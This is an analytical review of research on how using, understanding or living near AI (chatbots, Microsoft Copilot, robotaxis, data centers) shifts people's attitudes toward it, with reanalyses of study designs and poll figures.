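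Using AI for more personal matters can affect feelings toward it more strongly. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) assigned 89 people to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks about matters such as stress and personal struggles. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the assigned group, and satisfaction with AI by 11 points more. Because the comparison group could also use AI, these differences reflect the effect of adding this particular kind of use.

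Two studies found similar changes. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, though they made that choice immediately afterward. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to an AI model and told it more about themselves over repeated sessions. Attachment is different from approval, however, since a person can feel close to a chatbot and still want the government to regulate its maker.

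### Whether the effect spreads to AI in general

Experiments give conflicting results on whether liking a chatbot makes people more favorable to AI as a whole. The largest, reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), involved 1,041 working-age adults in the UK in July 2023. Everyone did three work tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

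Before collecting any data, Haslberger and colleagues predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI. But people in the ChatGPT group saw no greater risk to their own jobs, and they became more likely to think that AI would benefit them and society. They were also less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on its use, but they became more supportive of progressive social policies. The researchers suggest that participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who would not.

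Schmidt and colleagues found much less of this. The short conversation in their study reduced fear of AI in concrete areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and it did not change people's hopes about what AI could do for society. The two results do not necessarily conflict. With 220 participants, Schmidt and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect that Haslberger and colleagues had enough people to detect. The participants also differed, because everyone in the UK experiment already had a ChatGPT account. Half an hour with ChatGPT might have had a different effect on people who had avoided it until then.

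The effect of using a chatbot also depends on what people do with it. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had people spend three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT in a laboratory. Using it increased their acceptance of AI, especially when they explored it with some guidance and no practical task. This kind of use also encouraged what the researchers call solutionism, the belief that technology can solve all major problems, which they warn can include "uncritical beliefs" about what AI will be able to do. Most people at work use AI to complete tasks, so their attitudes may change less than those of people who explore it.

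These experiments took minutes or hours, and people who have just tried an impressive new tool may feel differently a month later. The systems have also changed a lot since then, so an experiment with a 2023 chatbot is only a rough guide to how people would react to the AI agents of late 2026, which can do much more of their jobs.

### What the North Carolina pilot can show

A pilot at the North Carolina Department of Transportation had less encouraging results. In 2025 the department gave about 175 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel (and a different product from GitHub Copilot). In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026) surveyed the employees before they got access and again in the eighth and final week, and matched the two sets of answers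 for 124 people. Most of them (81%) reported little or no earlier use of the tool.

Copilot's perceived usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, so people found it less useful than they had expected. Trust, ease of use and the intention to keep using it all rose slightly, but not by statistically significant amounts. People may have remained willing to use Copilot because they still rated its usefulness above neutral.

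People also became more selective about what they used Copilot for. Across the study's subgroups combined, about 74% had expected to use it for data and charts, but 43% reported doing so. The share fell from 62% to 34% for presentations and rose from 88% to 92% for summarizing. One employee complained that "the functionality in Excel is lacking." People seem to have learned what the tool does well, as a general loss of enthusiasm would not explain such different changes across tasks.

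Many employees who started with strong views of Copilot changed them. Shoghli and colleagues clustered employees by their first answers into 35 skeptics, 70 "cautiously positive" users and 19 champions. By the end, 40% of the skeptics had moved up to the cautiously positive group, and 68% of the champions had moved down to one of the other groups. Using expectation-confirmation theory, the researchers interpret this as Copilot exceeding the skeptics' low expectations and falling short of the champions' high ones.

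Chance could explain much of this movement. Skeptics who change groups can only move up and champions can only move down, so random variation in their answers would look like convergence. The skeptics lost 14 people but gained 10, and the champions lost 13 but gained 9. If using Copilot had moved everyone toward the middle, both groups should have shrunk by much more than a net four people each.

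The table gives a rough estimate of how much of the change regression to the mean could explain. The study does not report the correlation between its two rounds of answers, so the estimate uses Annenberg's figure of 0.64. It starts from the average score after the pilot and assumes that each group kept 0.64 of its original distance from the average.

| Starting group | Usefulness before | Usefulness after | Predicted from regression | Trust before | Trust after | Predicted from regression |
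|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics (35) | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.11 | 2.61 | 2.84 | 2.86 |
| Cautiously positive (70) | 4.01 | 3.81 | 3.72 | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| Champions (19) | 4.75 | 3.95 | 4.20 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 3.89 |

The skeptics' trust rose by 0.23, close to the rise of about 0.25 expected from regression if Copilot had no special effect on them. Their average rating of its usefulness did not change. The 40% who moved up are therefore poor evidence that using AI wins over skeptics.

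The champions' ratings fell further than regression to the mean predicts. Their rating of usefulness dropped by 0.80. The fall in the average for all employees accounts for about 0.23 of this and regression for 0.32, which leaves 0.25 unexplained. For trust, regression accounts for about half of the drop. Assuming a lower correlation would explain more of the champions' fall, but it would also predict a rise in the skeptics' rating of usefulness, which did not happen. So some of the champions' fall may reflect real disappointment. It is hard to be confident with only 19 people, especially as their first scores were so near the top of the scale that they had little room to rise.

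Regression to the mean does not explain the fall in usefulness scores across the whole sample, unless the pilot happened to attract people who were feeling unusually keen at the time. A change in the wording of the questions might explain it. Before the pilot, employees judged whether Copilot "will improve my job performance." Afterward, the researchers reworded the statements to refer to experience. An employee who believed throughout that Copilot would be very useful once she mastered it could truthfully report that it hadn't helped much in eight weeks, and her score would fall even though her opinion hadn't changed. The rewording makes sense for testing expectation-confirmation theory, which compares what people expected with what they got, but it makes the scores a poor measure of attitude change. Employees also had to complete the first survey to take part in the pilot, so some may have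 exaggerated their enthusiasm.

Their worries changed more than their ratings did. The share worried about accuracy fell from about 74% to 44%, and the share worried about privacy and data from 56% to 22%. Worries about jobs and skills, which included becoming too dependent on AI, rose from about 17% to 44%. These changes involved the whole sample and are too large to attribute to chance.

But the pilot had no control group, so it cannot show whether using Copilot caused these changes. The department trained employees in privacy and security, told them not to enter confidential information and required them to check Copilot's output. This could have reduced their worries about privacy and accuracy even if they had hardly used Copilot. News about AI and jobs may also have made employees outside the pilot more worried about jobs. Training everyone but giving Copilot to only a random half would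 have helped separate the effect of using it from these other causes.

In the UK experiment, using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs, but this finding and the rise in job worries could both be right. The UK experiment has the stronger design. However, a half-hour survey gives people little time to notice that they are losing practice at writing, or that their manager has started to expect more from them. The North Carolina question also covered skills, not just replacement.

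### Changes over a year

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed people for longer. In August 2025 they recontacted the participants in Chandra and colleagues' five-week chatbot study, and 114 of the original 149 replied. Average self-rated dependence on AI had risen from 6.01 in June 2024 to 6.87, on a scale from 5 to 20. The average was still close to the bottom of the scale, and only 41% of participants scored higher than at the start.

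Positive attitudes toward AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale over the same period, and negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. Suh and colleagues conclude that people's positive and negative feelings about AI had both weakened while they came to depend on it more. New technologies plausibly become ordinary in this way. For example, many people would struggle without their email program, though few have strong feelings about it.

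It is somewhat doubtful that negative attitudes fell. Researchers who use this attitude scale commonly reverse the scores on the negative statements, so that a higher number means a more favorable view. If Suh and colleagues did so, the fall from 3.45 to 3.17 would mean that negative attitudes had grown stronger and that participants had become less favorable toward AI overall. The starting scores fit this reading fairly well, since it would be unusual for the same people to agree with both the positive and the negative statements. The scoring of the negative statements does not affect the findings that positive attitudes fell and dependence rose.

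The panel also does not show that a year of use caused these changes. It had no group of non-users, and both AI systems and the news about them changed a lot between 2024 and 2025. The closest available test is to compare the two original groups. A year after the five weeks of assigned use, participants who had been assigned to use AI scored 3.71 on positive attitudes, and those who had used it as they liked scored 3.55. Neither this difference nor the difference in dependence was statistically significant. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate lasting effect, but the large gains in attachment had evidently not led to a large change in attitudes toward AI.

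When enthusiasm for AI is falling generally, using it may slow the decline. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* describes a survey that asked people about AI in healthcare on two occasions. Enthusiasm fell overall, but people who started with a positive view were more likely to keep it if they had used ChatGPT. Among those who first answered "don't know," almost three in ten ChatGPT users later said they saw benefits, about twice the share among non-users. Comparing people with the same starting view removes one kind of selection bias, but the undecided people who chose to try ChatGPT may already have been leaning toward a positive view.

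### Which attitudes use seems to change

Using an AI tool most clearly changes people's opinions of that particular tool. In randomized experiments, people who used a chatbot or coding assistant came to enjoy it more, fear it less or find it more useful. The fall in opinion in the North Carolina pilot contradicts this less than it seems to, because employees there were comparing Copilot with their own hopes for it, while the engineers in *Dear Diary*, which found a rise, started out unsure that such tools were useful at all. Expectation-confirmation theory would predict this difference if expectations before use were lower in the trial than in the pilot, as they probably were.

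Trust in the accuracy of AI's answers seems to change little with use. It stayed roughly level in both *Dear Diary* and the North Carolina pilot, even though their results on usefulness were opposite. This may be because users see the tool get many things right and some things wrong. That would also explain why many Americans use AI for research without trusting it most of the time.

The evidence is thinner on opinions about AI's effect on society. A session with ChatGPT can make these opinions more favorable, at least among people who already have an account, but no experiment has shown that the change lasts. Support for limits on AI also fell in the UK experiment, which is hard to reconcile with Annenberg's finding that heavy users and non-users differ only slightly on regulation. The effect may wear off, or everyday use may cause worries about errors and colleagues' jobs that half an hour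 of set tasks does not.

If using AI has only a small or short-lived effect on people's views of its impact on society, much of the gap between 86% and 29% in Google's survey must exist because people who already favored AI were more likely to use it. Giving AI to people who avoid it would then make many of them like the tool better, but they would still be much less enthusiastic about AI than people who chose to use it.

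## Whether understanding AI makes people more willing to accept it

Most science communication researchers have abandoned the deficit model, the common assumption that people distrust new technologies because they don't understand them and that better explanations would win them over. These researchers consider the model too simple, but some research on AI still uses it. For example, *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* relies on it to link knowledge of AI with seeing more benefits and fewer risks, while acknowledging that it has been "heavily criticized."

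Some of the best evidence against the deficit model comes from nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the mid-2000s few Americans had heard much about it, and polls found that those who had were more favorable than the rest. Some researchers inferred that support would grow as more people learned about it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this in an experiment with 1,862 Americans. They gave about 350 people one paragraph on nanotechnology's benefits and one on its possible risks, gave the others only a short neutral definition, and then asked everyone whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

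The extra information divided people. It made those with individualistic and hierarchical values more likely to think the benefits would outweigh the risks, and those with egalitarian and communitarian values more likely to think the reverse. Individualistic and hierarchical people were also more likely to have heard of nanotechnology already. Kahan and colleagues concluded that familiarity had not caused the favorable views in the polls. They thought a pro-technology outlook had probably led people both to like nanotechnology and to learn about it, which would be a selection effect.

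Two paragraphs give people little understanding of how a technology works, though. The experiment shows how people react to a little balanced information about something they have barely heard of, and most people are now more familiar with AI than that.

### People who know less about AI are often keener to use it

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups about this in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, and between 64% and 74% of each group made that prediction. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

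Seven studies mostly found the opposite, that people (or countries) with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it or to have it used. This pattern appears as negative numbers in the table, which converts the paper's regression results to correlations so that the studies are easier to compare.

| Study | Participants | Measure of AI literacy | Measure of receptivity | Correlation |
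|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Index of AI skills and jobs | Agreement with four statements about AI products and companies | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25-question test | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | 17-question test | Reported use of five kinds of AI tools | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | 25-question test | Preference for AI over a human on 5 tasks | −0.32 |
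| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17-question test | The same four statements as in Study 1 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25-question test | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | 17-question test | Preference for AI over a human on 10 tasks | Depends on the task |

The comparison of countries has the largest correlation but is probably the weakest evidence. Its index draws on data like AI job titles, programming activity and coursework, so it mostly reflects how many specialists a country has, not what an ordinary citizen knows. Countries with many specialists also tend to be richer. When Tully and colleagues controlled for life expectancy, education and income together, the link shrank by about 40%, though it remained statistically significant. Even a strong link between countries wouldn't show that less literate people within each country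 are more receptive.

The other six studies tested individuals. One question is which of four things AI does not power (a basic calculator), and another is how supervised machine learning algorithms learn (from labeled data). Some questions only touch on AI, such as one about US rules on sharing medical records. At least one has a debatable answer. The correct term for a system that can do any intellectual task a human can is supposed to be "general AI," and "strong AI" counts as wrong, although many people use the terms interchangeably. Scores on the 17-question test also correlated at 0.51 with scores on a general knowledge quiz. However, the link between AI literacy and use remained after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, desire for autonomy, gender and readiness to adopt technology.

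### Magic, awe and the kind of task

Tully and colleagues think AI appeals more to people who don't know how it works because it seems magical to them. Suppose an AI system predicts which jokes people will find funny. Someone who knows little about AI may think this takes a sense of humor and be amazed that a machine has one. Someone who knows more will see a program matching patterns in data, which is less exciting.

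Perceived magic is a plausible explanation, but the support for it is fairly thin. People with lower literacy scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry," and they reported more awe. But perceived magic explained only an estimated 10% to 30% of the link in Study 4. In Study 5, magic and awe together explained at least half of the link, but that link was very small. An experiment in the paper's appendix tested the explanation more directly by describing AI-generated music to 1,032 people as either magical or practical, then asking how likely they were to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. The link between literacy and likelihood of using AI was somewhat stronger after the magical description (−0.12 versus −0.06), but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

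The evidence against some other explanations is stronger. People with low scores were keener on AI even though they rated it as less capable in Study 5 and about equally capable in a smaller follow-up. They also thought it less ethical to have AI do the tasks and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. The deficit model therefore predicts fear reasonably well, since people who knew more were less afraid, but it predicts willingness to use AI badly. A campaign to explain AI might make people less afraid of it but also less interested in it.

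The type of task also matters. In Study 6, the link was weaker for tasks that people thought required objective data more than intuition. Study 7 used ten pairs of tasks, each with one task that seems to need distinctly human qualities and one that doesn't. For example, writing an opinion piece was paired with checking a news outlet's sources, and end-of-life counseling with analyzing medical test results. Participants saw only one kind, chosen at random. For each extra correct answer on the test, preference for AI was 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale for the more human tasks and 0.08 points higher for the others. So people who understand AI better seem to be choosier about where to use it, which is hard to describe as either acceptance or rejection.

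The researchers suggest that companies selling AI to consumers with lower AI literacy may benefit from promoting an "aura of magic," though they warn against exploiting these consumers. Tully has also argued for teaching people about AI. Futurism's *Mirror World* quotes her as saying that consumers should know enough "to understand when AI might have important limitations."

### What the reanalysis of past use narrows

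Study 3 is modest in size but important because it was the only study to ask individuals about AI tools they had actually used. The others asked about general attitudes or hypothetical choices. Participants in Study 3 reported how often in the past six months they had used writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. The original analysis averaged the five answers.

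Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth*, reanalyzed the public data and found the same overall link. He then separated writing assistants from the other four tools and used a model that ranks answers like "never" and "once or twice" without assuming equal steps between them. With age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in literacy (a little over two correct answers) had a coefficient of −0.090 for use of writing assistants, which was not statistically significant (p = .387). For the other tools the coefficient was −0.377, which was highly significant, and the same increase in literacy was associated with 32% lower odds of having used such a tool at all.

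In the model's predictions, the chance of never having used one of the other tools rises from 50% for people two standard deviations below the average literacy score to 82% for people two above it. For writing assistants, it rises only from 27% to 35%. Inouzhe Valdes concludes that people with low literacy had tried a wider range of less common AI tools, but that the study is not good evidence that they are more receptive to AI in general.

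Literacy may still be related to the use of writing assistants. With the controls that Tully and colleagues used, the coefficient for writing assistants was −0.290 and statistically significant (p = .010), and Inouzhe Valdes says the relationship should not be read as truly zero. It is also uncertain whether the relationship differs between the two kinds of tools. In a simpler model of average use, the estimates were −0.08 for writing assistants and −0.21 for the other tools, but the margin of error on the first includes the second.

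The reanalysis doesn't cover the other six studies. In one of these, Study 2, students with lower scores were more willing to use a text-writing chatbot for assignments. But the students were predicting their own behavior, and other evidence on actual chatbot use fits the reanalysis better. In the August 2025 survey by Mishra, regular AI users were about as likely as the general public to know how a chatbot produces its replies. Tully and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis.

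Careless answering might also explain part of the original result. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a literacy test and score near the middle of the other scales. For each of the less common tools, 65% to 78% of participants in Study 3 had never used it, so random clickers would look like unusually keen users. They would stand out much less on writing assistants, which about two-thirds of participants had used. Inouzhe Valdes found this pattern.

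But careless answering probably doesn't explain the whole result. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the significance of the result. In Study 6, Tully and colleagues excluded people who failed such checks or admitted to answering at random, and a correlation of −0.19 remained. In Study 3, the only check screened out just four people.

### When "understanding" means confidence or experience

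Some studies find that people with higher AI literacy like AI more, but many of these measure literacy by asking people to rate themselves. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a systematic review, describes a survey of 205 nursing students in which literacy correlated with favorable attitudes at 0.32 to 0.52. The students completed the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale, which has no right or wrong answers. Its statements include "I can use AI applications or products to improve my work efficiency," according to *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, which used the same scale. Someone who agrees with that already thinks AI is useful, which helps explain why the scale predicts liking AI. The correlations are much weaker evidence that people who know how AI works like it more.

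A similar problem affects *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023), the study mentioned earlier that linked familiarity with AI to support for autonomous vehicles and surgery, but not weapons. It analyzed surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. For the 2020 survey, it scored people's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on their use of AI at home or work, their use of recommendation systems such as Netflix's, and their answers to two knowledge questions. High rather than low familiarity was associated with 9% more support for autonomous vehicles, 10% more for autonomous surgery and 6% more for autonomous cyber defense.

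When the researchers analyzed the parts of the score separately, the questions about use predicted support, but the knowledge questions did not. The researchers suggest that the knowledge questions may have been too hard. Either way, the study is evidence about people who use AI rather than people who understand it, so it conflicts less with the findings of Tully and colleagues than it first seems to.

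Horowitz and colleagues also argue that people are less willing to let AI take over tasks they are used to doing themselves. Their main evidence comes from ride-sharing apps. Of people who had never used one before the pandemic, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had. The researchers reason that passengers have already handed the driving to someone else, so handing it to a machine is a smaller change. The gap remained after they controlled for demographic factors and familiarity with AI, but people who were quick to adopt ride-sharing apps may simply like new technology.

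A more direct test compares people who drive with people who don't. Those without a driver's license supported autonomous vehicles slightly more than those with one (2.52 versus 2.37 on a four-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 123 people had no license, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Some of them may also have been unable to drive for health reasons, which could affect how useful they would find a self-driving car.

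The evidence from where people live is mixed. People in the ten states with the most car manufacturing were less supportive of autonomous vehicles, as the contempt theory might predict, though fear of losing jobs could also explain this. But people in the ten states with the most healthcare employment were more supportive of autonomous surgery. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites the study for the claim that familiarity with a task might reduce support for automating it. That claim is plausible, but this study barely tests it.

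### What happens when people learn more

Tully and colleagues' studies didn't change how much anyone knew about AI, so they can't show whether learning about it makes people less receptive. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment that did try to change what people knew, by having some participants play the part of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as it went through training. Afterward they reported higher AI literacy than a control group (55.2 versus 51.4). Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among those who did the exercise and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group. The researchers suggest this was because both groups learned about AI's limitations. The extra literacy seems to have had little effect on trust, at least in the short run.

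People can also learn to be wary of a particular use of AI without turning against AI as a whole. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. A brief warning that chatbots can be told to persuade people, and may choose their facts to do so, cut the change in people's beliefs by about half. It did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI more broadly.

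Other information about AI can raise people's worries. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote arguing that superhuman AI would threaten humanity with extinction. After the 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' views before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

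Of about 180 attendees, 89 could be matched across the two surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from one range to another.

People who had heard less about the topic beforehand changed their minds more:

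| Had heard or read about AI existential risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The "experts" were self-described, and their 20% is two people. The pattern among the others is clearer and has a simple explanation. People who already knew the arguments had less to learn from hearing them again.

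The audience was far from typical, since people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. There was also no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to give higher estimates right after the talk. Kahan and colleagues had compared separate groups partly because people asked the same question twice may change their answer to seem open-minded. Soares was also evaluating the effect of his own talk.

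Even if the talk raised people's worries, the effect may not have lasted. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between attendees' earlier exposure to these arguments and their estimates before the talk. If hearing the arguments permanently raised estimates, attendees who had heard a great deal about them should have arrived more worried than newcomers. But newcomers who choose to spend an evening on human extinction may be unusually worried already, which could also explain the result.

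## People who live near data centers and driverless cars

People can come into contact with AI without using a chatbot or knowing how one works. A driverless taxi may pass them at a crosswalk, or a data center may be built on the farmland behind their house. People in cities with driverless taxis have more confidence in them than people elsewhere do. People who live near a working data center view data centers much as everyone else does, but proposals for new ones meet fierce local opposition.

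### Riding in a robotaxi and sharing the street with one

Robotaxis are taxis that drive themselves, usually with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs them in Phoenix, San Francisco and a growing number of other US cities. Batur and Pendyala (2026) report that only about one in 14 of the 8,567 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026 had ridden in a driverless vehicle.

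The market research company JD Power (2024) found that 76% of robotaxi riders felt confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of non-riders in the general population. Living in a robotaxi city was therefore associated with 14 points more confidence, and having ridden in one with another 42. The city figures are fairly rough because, according to EVMagz, only 773 of the 3,773 respondents lived in a robotaxi city.

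JD Power sees these gaps as signs that experience builds trust. But people choose to ride, and in an earlier edition of the study, JD Power (2023) called riders "new-tech adopters." In a San Francisco Chronicle poll reported in Mass Transit, men, college graduates and people under 65 were somewhat more favorable to driverless cars than others. If these groups also ride more often, part of the 42-point gap reflects who rides rather than the effect of riding.

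In the 2023 edition, 47% of riders said they gained trust during a ride. How much of the gap between riders and non-riders this explains depends on what those riders thought beforehand. If they all went from not being confident to being confident, only about 29% of riders would have been confident before their first ride, slightly fewer than the non-riders in the same cities, and riding could explain the whole gap. If most of them already trusted the cars and came to trust them a bit more, riding would explain little of it. Surveying people before and after their first ride would settle this.

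Selection is less likely to explain the 14-point difference associated with living in a robotaxi city, since few people move to a city like Phoenix for its robotaxis. The difference may understate the effect, because the keenest residents have already taken a ride and are no longer non-riders. But companies may have launched first in cities where people already liked new technology. Living near robotaxis also doesn't make most people comfortable with them. In 2023, only 27% of non-riders in JD Power's study were comfortable sharing the road with robotaxis.

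In San Francisco, strong opposition to driverless cars fell from 35% to 16% in about two years, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). The July 2025 poll of 802 city voters, by a political group that favors driverless cars, also found that two-thirds supported them. National confidence barely changed over a similar period. In another JD Power study, reported in Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026), the confidence index was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026.

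Something therefore changed in San Francisco but not nationally, and the most obvious explanation is the driverless cars. Many residents rode in them during those years, so the poll can't separate the effect of riding in the cars from the effect of sharing the street with them. The cars on the street also changed, because Cruise, a Waymo rival whose car dragged an injured pedestrian in the city in October 2023, has since closed its robotaxi business.

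People elsewhere remain wary. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in a 2025 survey by the motoring association AAA, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. In Denver, where Waymo was preparing to launch, 58% of voters who hadn't ridden in a robotaxi thought they were unlikely to, and 32% thought they probably would, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026).

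Knowing more about driverless cars doesn't seem to improve people's attitudes toward them much. Over two years, the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58%, while JD Power's index stayed flat.

### Proposals for new data centers

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 survey in which 71% of people opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. When Gallup asked a similarly worded question about nuclear power plants, 53% were opposed.

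Other polls find less opposition, partly because they word the question differently or offer a neutral answer. The lowest recent figure comes from Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies. In its May survey of 6,872 registered voters, 34% said they would oppose a data center near their home and 38% said they would support one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

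Polls that repeat the same question show opposition to nearby data centers rising fast. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 75% a year later in polls by Heatmap Pro, the research arm of a climate news site. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. The newest poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, is from late November.

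In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) tracked 47 local measures on data centers in the November 2026 elections. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes overall. These places aren't typical, since many had put the question on the ballot because of a dispute. But the result shows that the opposition found in polls is serious enough to affect how people vote.

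### Living near a working data center

*Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) uses a Pew survey of 8,512 adults to compare people who live within five miles of an existing or planned data center with people who don't. The two groups had similar views of how data centers affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs, and were about equally likely to have heard of data centers.

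This is good evidence that living within five miles of a data center has little effect on attitudes, but many people who live that close probably don't know it is there. Seets and Radde estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data center. Fortune (2026) reports that in Milltown's poll, only 23% thought there might be one near their home, including 8% who were sure. Most data centers are in urban areas, where a windowless building four miles away is easy to miss. People close enough to hear the fans may feel differently, but they are too few to change the average.

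In the Milltown poll, only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, which led Axios to report that few opponents live near one. If Fortune is right that 8% of all Americans know of one nearby, opponents are as likely to know of one as anyone else, so the poll doesn't show that they live unusually far away.

News about data centers seems to affect people's opinions of them more than living near one does. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026), 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. People who already dislike data centers may also read more about them.

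Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) describes an April poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group. The poll separated counties with working data centers from counties with disputes over them, and included extra interviews in the contested counties.

| Voters surveyed | Hearing a lot or some about local data centers | View of data centers |
|---|---|---|
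| All voters | 35% | 39% favorable, 35% unfavorable |
| Counties with existing data centers | 38% | Close to all voters |
| Counties with planned data centers | 43% | Close to all voters |
| Contested urban and suburban counties | 46% | Close to all voters |
| Contested rural counties | 54% | 34% favorable, 46% unfavorable |

Only the contested rural counties stand out. The pollsters interviewed 272 voters there, enough that an 11-point difference in unfavorable views is unlikely to be chance. But a county counts as contested partly because residents opposed a data center, so the poll can't show whether the dispute caused the unfavorable views or resulted from them. Counties are also large, and many of these voters may live far from any site.

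Seets and Radde found that 87% of working data centers are in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. The indifference of people who live near data centers now is therefore a poor guide to how people near the planned ones will react.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and Loudoun County, outside Washington, D.C., has the densest cluster in the world. In a winter 2024–25 poll of 806 adults, the VCU Wilder School found that 40% of people in Northern Virginia wanted the state to allow more data centers and 46% didn't. In western Virginia, which has far fewer, 52% were in favor. The regional samples were small, but the results suggest that living among many data centers made people less supportive of adding more.

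Since then, support for new data centers has fallen across the state. Halper, Clement and colleagues, in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*, report a March 2026 poll of 1,101 registered voters in which 35% said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, down from 69% in 2023. Support fell even in regions far from the cluster, so living near data centers can't be the main reason for the decline.

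### Who gains, who pays and who chooses

A robotaxi benefits the person riding in it, and anyone who dislikes robotaxis can refuse to ride. Other people on the street bear some of the risk and delays, but most of them could order a ride themselves, and they can watch how the cars behave.

Living near a data center doesn't give people a better chatbot, but it exposes them to noise they can't avoid without moving. This would help explain why heavy AI users in the summer 2026 Annenberg survey opposed local data centers about as often as non-users did.

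In an earlier survey of registered voters, conducted in December 2025, Clark and Halsey found instead that moderate and heavy users of AI were 20% more supportive of a local data center than others (*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, 2026). They used an opt-in panel, and about a quarter of their respondents were still undecided, so the Annenberg result is probably a better guide to opinion now. Users may also have been more favorable at the time and since changed their minds along with everyone else.

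Data centers bring local benefits, mainly jobs and tax revenue. A Virginia legislative commission found that the economic benefit comes mostly during construction, while growing demand for electricity is likely to raise consumers' costs, according to the VCU Wilder School's summary of its report. Residents see a higher electricity bill every month, but few notice when the tax revenue spares them a tax increase.

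In Loudoun County, 51% of voters thought data centers helped pay for local government, but 51% also thought they made their own tax bills worse. Halper and colleagues note that the county cut property taxes by 30% over the past decade. An academic whose school co-sponsored the poll blames poor messaging by the companies. Some of these voters may have a point, though. If the 30% refers to the tax rate, rising home values could still have pushed up what people paid. (Only 160 of the voters polled lived in Loudoun County, so the percentages are approximate.)

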